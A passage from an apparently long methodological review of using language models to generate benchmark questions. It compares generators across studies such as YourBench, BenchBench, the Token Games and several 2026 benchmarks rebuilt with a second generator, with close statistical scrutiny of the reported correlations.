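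In their trial on newly published documents, Gemma 3 12B and 27B outscored every other model, including GPT-4.1, on open-ended questions about two academic papers, although they ranked in the middle on multiple-choice questions about the same papers. Perhaps the Gemma models are unusually good at working out what an unfamiliar document probably contains, or the wording of their answers may happen to suit the judge. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no human-written questions for comparison. The reported rank correlations, 0.91 for multiple-choice and 0.97 for open-ended questions, compare the two generated tests with each other, so they show only that the method ranks models consistently from one document to the next.

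### How grounded questions go wrong

Small generators most often failed by giving wrong answers. Maverick was given the passage and rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 10. The larger generators scored above 9.5 and the smaller ones noticeably lower. The weakest models sometimes miscopied or misread the answer even when it was in the text they were given.

The problem with stronger models was that they didn't keep to the passage. For example, o4-mini added facts from its training, and Maverick rated o4-mini's questions relatively low for groundedness. Medium-sized models did well because they mostly rearranged what the passage contained. An added fact may well be true, but the answer key then depends on the generator's training, which grounding is meant to prevent. Added facts also make the citation check less useful, since a program can't find a quotation for something that isn't in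 the text.

Phi-4 strayed further from its source. Given a passage about Queen Victoria's lonely childhood under the strict rules of her mother and Sir John Conroy, it generated a question that the passage doesn't answer: how the British Empire's educational policies in the late 19th and early 20th centuries shaped the leadership qualities needed in the 21st.

The third failure was that some capable models wrote questions so long and detailed that they gave the answer away. An answer-key check would miss this. In the worst case, GPT-4.1 mini, nearly all the test-takers scored close to 100% on the multiple-choice test, and its Pearson correlation with the human test was 0.28, the lowest of the 13.

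Two questions on the same passage about antibiotic resistance illustrate the problem. GPT-4.1 mini generated a question about how the overuse of antibiotics, "particularly in livestock", helps accelerate resistance, and what this means for global health. In the correct option, overuse selects for resistant strains, followed by treatment failures and more resistant infections. In two of the wrong options, less resistance develops, and in the third, antibiotics in livestock have no significant effect. All three contradict the question's premise that overuse accelerates resistance, so a careful reader could find the answer without knowing any biology.

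Maverick's question was shorter, at 22 tokens (the word fragments that models process) against 37. It asked for the main way antibiotics in livestock lead to resistant bacteria in humans. The correct option was selective pressure, and one of the wrong ones was the direct transfer of resistant bacteria through the food chain. That option is much more tempting, perhaps too tempting, since resistant bacteria do reach people through food and the question is about bacteria in humans. The wrong options that best separate strong test-takers from weak ones are also the most likely to be partly right, so the generator needs some understanding of the subject to write options that are tempting but still wrong.

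Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail in a long question helps a test-taker recall relevant material from training. Across generators, longer questions did go with inflated scores, though the relationship was rough. Longer answer options didn't go with inflated scores, except in GPT-4.1 mini's questions. But the generators' questions differed in more than length, and GPT-4.1 mini's also had weak wrong options. Shortening the same questions while changing nothing else would test the explanation better.

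*SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library catalogue tasks, cites an experiment in which Gill and colleagues had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new questions met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written originals.

Mixing generators offers some protection because it dilutes the flaws of any one model. The pool of five ranked second, behind Maverick, on the 12 multiple-choice datasets, even though it included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Someone still has to choose the models for the pool, and Majurski and Matuszek recommend first checking the candidates on datasets with human-written questions.

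### Rebuilding MMLU-Pro from textbooks

In most of the 12 datasets, the answer is a fact that the passage states outright. Majurski and Matuszek therefore also tried a harder task, reproducing part of the academic test MMLU-Pro. *MMLU-Pro* expanded MMLU's answer options from four to ten and added more questions that require reasoning. The replication used free textbooks in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics, physics and psychology, cut into blocks of about 4,000 tokens. The generator, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was not given the MMLU-Pro questions, and nobody matched topics between the two tests.

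The same 13 models took both tests. Their accuracies on the two tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.78, and their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.83. This is good agreement, given that the tests have little in common beyond the names of their subjects.

Majurski and Matuszek then checked 120 of the generated items by hand, 20 per subject.

| Subject | Correct, of 20 | Fully supported by the textbook, of 20 |
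|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 20 |
| Physics | 19 | 14 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 15 |
| Computer science | 18 | 18 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 18 |
| Psychology | 18 | 19 |
| Total | 111 of 120 | 104 of 120 |

The nine faulty items make an error rate of 7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. BenchMaker's hand check found the same rate for generators that had no documents. The generators, subjects and reviewers all differed, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much grounding helps, but a generator given a textbook can still write an answer key with errors.

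In physics and chemistry, most of the unsupported items were still correct. The generator had added something from memory, such as the formula ΔG = ΔH − TΔS in a question about melting salt. The faulty items often couldn't stand alone. Two computer science questions referred to a text that the test-taker wouldn't have. One mathematics question asked for a rational equation whose only apparent solution is excluded, and the key gave just one of the many valid equations. A judge model comparing responses with that key might reject a correct answer.

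Two of the reviewers' decisions show that "correct" can mean either factually true or supported by the source when an item is grounded in a document. A chemistry question asked what the protective film on stainless steel consists of "based on the descriptions provided", and the key was chromium oxide. That is true, but the reviewers marked the key wrong, partly because the textbook mentions only "an oxide layer". A physics question put renewables at 2.4% of Germany's electricity in 2020. The true share was close to half, but the table in the source was incomplete. The reviewers noted the problem but accepted the item because its answer followed from the table. A well-informed test-taker who correctly rejected the premise would lose the mark.

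Majurski and Matuszek think a stronger generator might make fewer such errors, but they ran this replication with only one generator. They also suggest having a second model look for faults while the questions are being written. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) builds such a pipeline around textbook chapters. One model works out a solution step by step before it writes the question, so a verifier only has to check each step and confirm that the answer follows. The verifier also checks that each wrong option is wrong and that the chapter supports the problem. If it finds a fault, it sends back a diagnosis for repair instead of discarding the question.

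Majurski and Matuszek also warn that their method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models. They expect that harder and subtler questions would require more careful control over what the generator reads. When one paragraph states the answer to a question, choosing an obscure fact can make the question difficult, but that mostly tests memory. In defence of the method, they argue that many applications run on cheaper, weaker models, and people need to choose between those too.

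### YourBench: 26 generators and human raters

Majurski and Matuszek relied on a judge model for most of their quality ratings, while Shashidhar and colleagues used human raters. In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Shashidhar and colleagues gave 26 generators with 3 to 671 billion parameters a collection of documents published after the start of March 2025. The generators were unlikely to have seen these documents in training, so they had to rely on the text. The raters then judged about 2,000 of the questions for validity.

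On average, about 85% of the questions were valid. o3 mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had the highest share at 96%, and Gemma 3 27B had 93%. If the 2,000 questions were split evenly, each generator wrote about 77, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 89% to 99% for o3 mini and 85% to 97% for Gemma. That is too few questions to tell which of the two is better, but o3 mini was clearly better than the average generator. By the sample-size rule used for BenchMaker's faulty items, detecting the same difference between test-takers would take about 7% more items with Gemma than with o3 mini, and about 28% more with an average generator.

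An appendix compares validity with price and parameter count. Neither predicts validity well, and some small, cheap models score close to the best. Gemma 3 27B was among the better generators in both studies, by human ratings in one and by rank agreement in the other. Together, these results are better evidence for a mid-sized model than either alone.

However, Shashidhar and colleagues found that the generators with the most valid questions often had the least varied ones. o3 mini scored low for diversity, while Qwen 2.5 32B was among the most diverse but had more invalid items. A generator can avoid mistakes by writing only questions about plainly stated facts, and such questions resemble one another. Majurski and Matuszek found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, whose questions scored well for clarity and correctness but were relatively repetitive. DeepSeek V3, the largest model in the YourBench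 comparison, did well on both validity and diversity, which is one result in favour of a strong generator that a validity score alone would not show.

Shashidhar and colleagues also rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU from a small amount of source text, for less than $15. The generated questions were harder than the originals but ranked the tested models in the same order (a Spearman correlation of 1). The later conference version is more convincing because it reproduces MMLU-Pro and tests 86 models, from 400 million to 405 billion parameters, with Pearson correlations between 0.91 and 0.99.

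These replications support document grounding rather than the use of weak generators. To compare generators, Shashidhar and colleagues would have needed to rebuild the benchmark with several of them and calculate the agreement for each. The datasets for the MMLU-Pro subjects on Hugging Face's *Your Bench* page all have o4-mini in their names, which suggests that one capable model wrote them. The 26-generator comparison covers validity and diversity, but not how well each generator's test would rank models. Only Majurski and Matuszek measured that for many generators, and they had far fewer test-takers.

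### How much the correlations can support

If a generated test ranks one model three places out of position, and the three models it passes each shift by one, the squared rank differences add up to 3² + 3 = 12. This lowers ρ from 1 to 0.97 with 13 models, but to 0.66 with six. *SynthDocBench* (2026), a generated test of document reading, compared its ranking of six models with that of the established benchmark MMLongBench-Doc and found the same value, 0.657. With six models, ρ has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

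Rank comparisons are even less reliable with only four models. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which tests models on artificial patient records, compared the rankings of four models before and after a second generator rewrote the text. The rank correlation (ρ) was at least 0.80 on three tasks and −0.40 on the fourth, where models with close scores changed places. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, and four of those give a ρ of at least 0.80, so two unrelated rankings would agree that well one time in six.

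Thirteen test-takers are enough to show that Llama 3.2 3B was a poor multiple-choice generator on the 12 datasets, but not to rank the better ones. For GPT-4.1's 0.80, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.94, which includes the values for Gemma 3 27B and Maverick. As with BenchMaker, the interval overstates the uncertainty of a direct comparison. Still, the gap of 0.03 between the 8B and 70B Llama models is smaller than the effect of moving one test-taker three places in a perfect ranking. The large shifts between 12 and six datasets also suggest that many of these values would change if the experiment were repeated. The evidence supports the claim that mid-sized generators did no worse than GPT-4.1, but not that Gemma 3 27B is a better generator than GPT-4.1.

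More test-takers reduce this noise, but YourBench's 86 were, like BenchMaker's 12, a mixed group that is fairly easy to rank. The largest had about a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. People choosing a model usually compare a few similar ones. A standard formula estimates what happens to a correlation r in a narrower group:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the spread of ability in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full one. The formula assumes that scores on one test rise in a straight line with scores on the other, with the same scatter everywhere. For a group with a third of the original spread, a correlation of 0.99 falls to 0.92, one of 0.95 to 0.71, and one of 0.91 to 0.59. Tests with correlations from 0.91 to 0.99 would therefore range from mediocre to very useful for comparing similar models. The best models are especially close together on MMLU-Pro,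 where the top score among the 127 models on LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro* page is already 0.896 out of 1.

The source datasets also made the generators' work easier. Turning one clear paragraph into a factual question is about the simplest task for a grounded generator, so the results probably overstate the smaller models' ability. Many of the passages and their human-written questions had been public for years, so the same doubts about training data apply as with BenchMaker's reference tests.

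Longer documents are much harder to work with. *XL-DocBench* (2026) generated 3,550 candidate questions about extra-long documents, and only 2,104 of them, or 59%, passed expert verification. Its automatic check could confirm only which chapters or sections a question depended on, so 194 experts answered the questions again and found the supporting pages themselves. Removing the easiest questions left 1,519, or 43% of the original candidates.

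## Ranking models as test designers: design skill against answering skill

In the document experiments, GPT-4.1's tests were no better than those of several smaller models. Writing tests may therefore be a separate skill from answering them. If so, a model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well it writes tests. BenchBench, from March 2026, examines this by ranking models as test writers.

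### How BenchBench ranks generators

Zheng and colleagues started from four human-made benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (working out what other people know, believe or want). Versions in English and Chinese, and with and without images, make nine variants. The domain cards given to the generators also include a few sample questions, and the prompt quotes snippets of these, so the generators had slightly more information than a list of topics.

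Every generator received the same quotas for the number of questions on each topic, in each format and at each of five difficulty levels, from simple recall to long chains of reasoning. About a quarter of the questions had to be "adversarial", meaning designed to target mistakes models typically make. After each batch, a program counted the questions still missing and requested more.

A program then removed items that failed a format check, and a judge model removed those it found ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly keyed. Zheng and colleagues call the share of items removed the "broken rate". Of 16,669 items, 14,893 survived. Ten test-takers answered these, and discrimination was calculated from the ones a program could mark.

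Six generators took part in all nine variants. For English computer science, Zheng and colleagues added two more generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which also took the tests. The table gives the pooled results for the six.

| Generator | Broken items | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 82.6% |
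| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 80.8% |

GPT-5 mini had the fewest broken items and the highest discrimination. The order below it is less certain. The item counts published with these results add up to only 5,137, about a third of the surviving items, so the averages may not cover the whole collection. The order also changes between variants. In Chinese computer science, the pooled table's last-place model, Qwen3-Next, had the highest discrimination (0.434), and its second-place model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last after the filters removed 23.9% of its items.

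### Hard questions and broken questions

Generators that write more faulty questions tend to produce tests with lower discrimination (Pearson correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are faulty.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the items on a test have an average discrimination of 0.30, and test-takers answer 85% of them correctly. If a tenth of the items are replaced with wrongly keyed ones, which have a discrimination of −0.10 and on which only 10% of test-takers are marked correct, the share of correct answers drops to 77.5%. The test looks harder, but its average discrimination has fallen to 0.26. Sound but harder questions could lower the score by the same amount without reducing discrimination.

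The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from the six rows of the table. With six points, it would need an absolute value of about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. It also depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, shrinking to −0.15 without that model. Among the eight generators for English computer science, it is 0.04. If errors made tests look hard, generators with more broken items should also have a lower share of correct answers, but the two are almost uncorrelated in the pooled table (0.06).

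The error explanation fits the results for medical questions with images, where Doubao had the most broken items (19.6%), the lowest share of correct answers (76.6%) and the lowest discrimination (0.105). But Qwen3-Next's computer science questions in Chinese were the hardest in their variant and also discriminated best, and the filters removed only 5% of them, so their difficulty was apparently real.

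The number of items removed at each difficulty level is better evidence, since it draws on all 16,669 items instead of six averages.

| Difficulty the generator declared | Items written | Removed by the filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (recall) | 2,272 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 16.0% |
| 5 (long reasoning) | 1,554 | 19.9% |

The removal rate is more than four times as high at the top difficulty level as at the bottom, and it is 18.5% for adversarial items compared with 8.1% for standard ones. So these generators' questions failed the checks more often when they were meant to be harder. Format may explain part of the increase, because the harder levels may contain more questions that require a structured answer. The filters removed 24% of those questions, compared with 6% of single-answer multiple-choice questions.

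The judge may also have wrongly flagged hard questions as broken. It saw each question with its key and a sample of the test-takers' answers, so a correct key could look wrong if most test-takers had missed the question. Two people independently checked 146 items from all six generators. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five items (3.4%), but they agreed on only one of the five, so even human judgements of what counts as broken are unreliable. The filters removed 10.7% of the whole collection, but the two rates are only loosely comparable because the sample wasn't purely random and the filters also removed items for breaking format rules.

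Without such checks, a low score doesn't prove that a generator writes good hard questions. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), which tests whether models understand indirect and playful Chinese online comments, eight models wrote questions and answered one another's. Most scored above 89% on Qwen's questions, while several scored below 50% on Llama's. Qwen 3.5 9B was the best answerer, so a strong answerer seems to have written the easiest questions. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether Llama's questions were more demanding or just more confusing. Faults can also make questions too easy. After people revised a subset to remove superficial clues and make the wrong options more plausible, all eight models scored between 30% and 40% on it.

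### Do better answerers write better tests?

Zheng and colleagues also compared the models' design skill with their answering skill. They measured design skill as

Z(discrimination) − Z(broken rate) − Z(share of items with negative discrimination),

where Z means the number of standard deviations above or below the average generator. The Spearman correlation with answering strength was 0.37. They conclude that benchmark design is a distinct ability, only moderately related to answering.

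That figure almost certainly rests on six models. Without ties, Spearman's ρ can take only certain values for a given number of models. With six, a total squared rank difference of 22 gives 1 − 132/210 = 0.37, whereas the nearest possible values with eight are 0.36 and 0.38. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this well about one time in four. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be negative, zero or nearly perfect.

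The choice of models also makes a link hard to detect. All six are mid-tier models, and a correlation shrinks when the range of ability is narrow, as with the similar models in the YourBench example. All six were also among the ten test-takers, so each helped determine the discrimination of its own items and may have had a small advantage on them. The prompts told the test-takers to give only their final answer, with no reasoning, so their ranking may differ from one in which they had time to think.

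Discrimination also depends on who takes the test. If all ten test-takers fail an item, its discrimination can't be calculated, even though the item might separate stronger models well. The index therefore favours generators whose questions suit this panel.

The English computer science variant allows a rough comparison of answering and writing skill across eight generators, because Zheng and colleagues report how accurately each developer's models answered questions from other developers' models. Four developers had two models on the panel, so their accuracies aren't exactly those of the generators. The rankings by accuracy and by discrimination correlate at only 0.26, but with so few models, two exceptions are enough to explain the weak correlation. Llama is last at answering and second at writing, while DeepSeek is third at answering and last at writing. The other six are in the same order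 in both rankings.

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) tested a wider range of models by having 18 of them duel one another. They ranged from GPT-4o, which came last, to GPT-5.5, one of the frontier models of the time. In each round, one model writes a short program that returns true or false, and its opponent has to find an input that makes the program return true. The writer must also supply an input that works, or it loses the round. Since a computer checks both inputs, a faulty answer key can't make a puzzle look hard.

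Henniger and Poesia measured writing skill as the share of duel rounds in which a model wrote a valid puzzle that its opponent failed to solve. Writing skill had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with solving skill, and GPT-5.4 was the best at both. Three models, one of which had taken part in the duels, then attempted all the puzzles. On average, their failure rates ranked the writers almost exactly as the duels had (ρ = 0.99), so the writers' success didn't depend on quirks of particular opponents.

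Comparing only models with similar solving ability can hide the relationship between solving and writing. In the same results, the models ranked fifth to tenth at solving all solved between 84% and 90% of valid puzzles. Among those six, the correlation between solving and writing is −0.37, so anyone who had tested only this group might have concluded that better solvers write slightly worse puzzles.

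The 0.81 probably overstates the link for ordinary tests. A puzzle writer has to solve its own puzzle and wins only if the opponent fails, so solving skill is part of the task. The writer of an ordinary test can start from a document that contains the answer. It also has to separate good test-takers from weaker ones, and a question that everyone fails can't do that. Even the duels had large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.7 was third at solving but won only 16.9% of its rounds as writer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth at solving and won 33.8%.

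Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, found a link of intermediate strength in mathematics. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question with an answer in each of 44 branches of the subject. The other models answered the questions and looked for errors, with human experts settling disputes that the judge models couldn't. Marro and colleagues then estimated two strengths for every model from

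P(B answers A's question successfully) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ))),

where β is B's strength at answering, α is A's strength at writing hard questions and catching errors in the answers, and δ is the extra difficulty of the particular question. The two strengths had a Spearman correlation of 0.69. This falls just short of the roughly 0.74 that eight models need for significance at the 5% level. The model also leaves out every question found to be ill-posed or wrongly answered by its writer, so a writer loses nothing in α for faulty questions. A measure that counted them would probably show a closer link, because weak models make more mistakes in their own answers.

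An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models set one another programming problems and described solving and setting as "decoupled". Their main example is o3-mini, which had the second-highest score for solving but set some of the easiest problems. However, each model set only five problems, one in each of five runs. Guo and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and their best solver, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also good at setting hard problems.

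Together, these experiments suggest that a model's answering skill helps identify generators that are clearly too weak, but is of little use for choosing between models of similar strength. Having those models write sample questions for the intended kind of test is a more informative way to choose.

### Designing a whole benchmark

A second project called BenchBench, published in May 2026, gave models more freedom. According to *Introducing BenchBench*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, each model received a report on existing benchmarks and had to invent a solvable one that frontier models would fail. Models that didn't succeed saw what had gone wrong and tried again over several rounds.

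GPT-5.2 was the only model to succeed. In its benchmark, Reimbursement Forensics, the solver gets a packet of travel expenses and must work out the total to be reimbursed, in cents. The packet contains traps such as voided receipts and duplicates. Scoring is easy because the answer is one number, but the task is difficult because the solver must apply many conditions at once.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the blog's author considered top models, wrote tasks that were either too easy for frontier models or impossible to solve. GPT-5.4 solved the other models' benchmarks best, but its own policy scenarios often turned into simple checklists. Gemini 3.5 Flash was better than Opus 4.6 at designing benchmarks but worse at solving them.

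These results are interesting as examples, but Strange Loop Canon gives no scores or item counts and describes the project as early-stage. A single success could be luck. GPT-5.5 failed here but placed second as a puzzle writer in Henniger and Poesia's duels. This may be because a puzzle writer can easily make a short program hard to satisfy, for instance by using cryptography, while a realistic office task has to be difficult and still have one defensible answer.

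More recent models also struggle to hit the right difficulty. *Agentic IT* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) had 16 models each build two benchmarks, one on turning questions into database queries and one on choosing software functions and filling in their arguments. Each model had to write at least 24 test cases and a program to score them, then run the test on four named models. Kalelioğlu wanted the strongest of the four to score between 40% and 60%, though the instructions didn't include that target. That model scored above 60% on 30 of the 32 benchmarks. On 20 of them, the best and worst test-takers scored less than 20 percentage points apart.

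The scores for design quality, based on a checklist that the models didn't see, ranged from 51.3% for Inkling Small to 74.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra came second for function calls but second to last for database queries. It ranked 12th on average, although it was the most expensive model at about $25 per benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro came seventh at about 70 cents. Kalelioğlu's ranking is very uncertain, because changing which checklist items count gives intervals averaging 32.7 points wide, more than the gap between first and last place. The top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were also the main judges, though Kalelioğlu's audit of their grades didn't establish favouritism.

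Some of the failures may come from the instructions. None of the 32 benchmarks included a check that blank answers score zero and correct answers get full marks. In a pilot whose prompt named these checks, the model ran them for both topics. So the models could probably have run them if the prompt had asked.

Information about the test-takers can also matter a great deal. In *Ask-E* (2026), a model has to write questions whose difficulty falls between the abilities of two specific models. It succeeded in 44.9% of attempts when it could first try out questions on the pair, compared with 16.3% when it couldn't. Zheng and colleagues' generators had no such trials, so their results combine skill at writing questions with luck in guessing how hard the panel would find them.

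### Why results about training data don't carry over

*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison of models that write training data. For their benchmark, AgoraBench, Kim and colleagues tested six generators in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In each field, the generators wrote new problems with answers, answered existing problems, and improved existing problem-answer pairs. Each generator produced 10,000 training examples per task. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the unfiltered examples.

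They scored a generator by how much its data improved this "student":

PGR = 100 × (S − S₀) / (S* − S₀).

S is the trained student's benchmark score, S₀ is its score before training, and S* is the score of the version Meta trained. PGR stands for performance gap recovered, so a PGR of 50 means the data produced half the improvement Meta achieved.

| Generator | Average score at solving problems | Average PGR, all tasks | PGR for new programming problems |
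|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 29.5 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 19.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 14.1 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 15.9 | 55.7 |

Kim and colleagues found no strong correlation between how well a model solves problems and how well it generates data. In programming, the smallest Llama wrote far more useful new problems than the largest Llama or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the overall averages give a Spearman correlation of 0.77, and the three best solvers are in the same order in both rankings. The correlation is below the 0.89 needed for significance with six models, so the averages can't establish a link or rule one out.

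Even a firm result would not apply directly to test writing, because only one of the three tasks, writing new problems with answers, resembles it. The correlation on that task alone is 0.60.

Training data and test data also have different purposes. A training example is useful if the student model learns from it, even if every other model finds it trivial, whereas a test item that every model solves does not help rank them. A few wrong answers among 10,000 training examples may do little harm because the student learns from all the examples together. But a wrong answer key in a test takes marks away from models that answer correctly, which distorts the ranking if the best models are the most likely to do so.

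The right generator for training data also depends on the student. Kim and colleagues found that the student's improvement was related to several properties of the data, including how predictable the answers were to the student before training. Llama 3.1 8B may have had an advantage because the student was the base version of the same model. That similarity doesn't help a model write tests unless the tests are meant for models like it.

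## Benchmarks of 2026 rebuilt with a second generator

The developer of a synthetic benchmark can test the effect of the generator directly by having a second model regenerate part of the benchmark, keeping the source material, prompts and test-takers the same. If the new version is harder or easier for every test-taker, the generator has affected the difficulty. If the test-takers rank in a different order, the ranking also depends on which model wrote the questions.

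Four benchmark papers published between June and November 2026 swap in a second generator, usually in an appendix. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests engineering knowledge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must read images and then operate software. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models identify when sharing one person's data can expose someone else. *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) contains questions about scenes from a robot's viewpoint.

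| Benchmark | Original generator | Second generator | What the swap changes | Size of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustrialKnowEval | Qwen-Plus | Claude Opus 5.5 | Family and strength | 300 questions each, 12 test-takers |
| MM-ToolSandBox | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Mostly family | 100 scenarios each, 4 test-takers |
| IDP-Bench | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Family and strength | 97 scenarios against 17, 8 test-takers |
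| ERQA-Plus | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-32B | Family, perhaps strength | 300 questions, no test-takers |

Unlike BenchMaker, which replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, none of the four changes only the generator's strength. This matters less if the results stay the same, because then neither family nor strength made much difference, unless their effects cancelled out. If the results change, the swap can't show which of the two was responsible.

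### Engineering questions from the same 100 texts

IndustrialKnowEval has 43,282 questions drawn from industrial standards, research papers and textbooks. Qwen-Plus wrote four questions from each text, one at each of four levels (memory, comprehension, reasoning and practical application). Wang and colleagues then gave 100 randomly chosen Chinese texts to Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, with the same template. Claude wrote one question per text at each of the first three levels, all with answer options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two sets of 300 questions.

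| Test-taker | Qwen-Plus's questions | Claude's questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 89.0 | 84.3 | +4.7 |
| Qwen-Plus | 78.7 | 80.0 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.7 | 78.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0 | 78.3 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 71.7 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | −3.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 | −4.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 73.0 | 77.0 | −4.0 |
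| Qwen3-14B | 72.0 | 75.0 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.7 | 66.3 | +5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 47.7 | +4.3 |

The average is 74.5% on both sets, and the 95% interval for every difference includes zero. So the stronger generator didn't write harder questions, probably because the text and the template had already determined most of what the questions could cover.

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation (ρ) of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.91. Converting ρ into a typical shift in rank makes that interval easier to interpret. With 12 test-takers, the squared rank differences add up to 286 × (1 − ρ), and the typical shift is the square root of that sum divided by 12.

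| ρ | Typical shift between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1.5 places |
| 0.79 (observed) | 2.2 places |
| 0.37 | 3.9 places |
| 0 (unrelated rankings) | 4.9 places |

The two generators could be nearly interchangeable, as the top of the interval implies, or the second ranking could be only a little better than a random order, as the bottom implies. The interval also accounts only for the random selection of these 100 texts, so a different dozen test-takers could give another result.

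Most of the agreement comes from the two ends of the table. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, is first on both sets, and the two Llama models are last. Among the nine models in between, the correlation is only about 0.49. GLM-4.5 moves from eighth place to joint third, and DeepSeek-V3.1 from joint fifth to tenth. But those nine models are within about eight points of one another on either set, and a score based on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points. They would probably have changed places whichever model wrote the questions.

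The full benchmark gives a rough idea of how much of the reshuffling is sampling noise. The 12 models' ranking on its 32,794 questions at the first three levels correlates at 0.92 with their ranking on Qwen-Plus's 300 questions and at 0.80 with their ranking on Claude's. Given the 0.92 figure, two independent Qwen-Plus batches should correlate with each other at about 0.92², or 0.85. The observed correlation between the Qwen-Plus and Claude rankings is 0.79, not far below that. This is a crude estimate from a single batch, but it suggests that sampling noise explains most of the reshuffling and that the change of generator added little.

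Wang and colleagues also checked for self-bias and found none. The two Qwen models did 2.6 points worse on Qwen-Plus's questions, relative to the other ten models, with an interval from 6.4 points worse to 1.1 points better.

The fourth level, which consists of open-ended questions about fault diagnosis and system design, was not part of the swap. The original generator did worst on these questions. Checks and reviewers removed 13.7% of them, compared with 10.0% at the other three levels. If a stronger generator would improve any part of this benchmark, it is probably this level.

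### Scenarios that fail before anyone takes the test

The items in MM-ToolSandBox are much harder to write than a multiple-choice question. Each needs a multi-turn conversation, a set of images, the starting data on a simulated phone, and the exact changes a successful agent would make. Ma and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator partly because it reliably produced this data in the required format.

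For the swap, GPT-5.4 started from the 258 outlines behind the official scenarios and did the next two steps, writing out the scenario and creating the data. In 80 cases, it failed to produce data in the right format, which rarely happened with Gemini. An automatic quality check rejected 78 of the remaining 178, leaving 100 scenarios, or 39% of the outlines.

The format failures show a real difference between the generators, but not necessarily a difference in strength. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are fairly close as agents on the full benchmark, succeeding in 41.5% and 48.1% of scenarios respectively. A pipeline whose developers picked the generator for its handling of one format is likely to suit that generator best. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in IDP-Bench, where three of the 20 scenarios from the newly added Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the automatic checks, compared with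 three of 100 from the older Qwen model.

The 78 rejections are harder to interpret because the ablation doesn't report how many of Gemini's scenarios were rejected, and because Gemini runs the model-based stages of the pipeline, apparently including the quality check. GPT-5.4's scenarios may have been worse, or the model checking them may have different tendencies from GPT-5.4.

All four agents tested on both sets scored lower on GPT-5.4's scenarios than on Gemini's. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 52% to 43%, GPT-5.4 from 39% to 31%, Qwen 3.5-397B from 37% to 36%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 35% to 26%. Only GPT-5.4 and Qwen swapped ranks, which gives a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.80. As with the four models in Synthetic Hospital, unrelated rankings would agree at least that well one time in six. GPT-5.4 and Qwen were also only two points apart on Gemini's scenarios, and each score has a standard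 error of about five points.

Ma and colleagues swapped generators to test whether the official scenarios favour Gemini models, but none of the four agents in the comparison was a Gemini model. Their results show only that GPT-5.4 gained no advantage on scenarios it had generated itself. On the full benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 0.7 points behind the leader, so even a slight advantage could have affected the top rankings.

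### The same average with different findings

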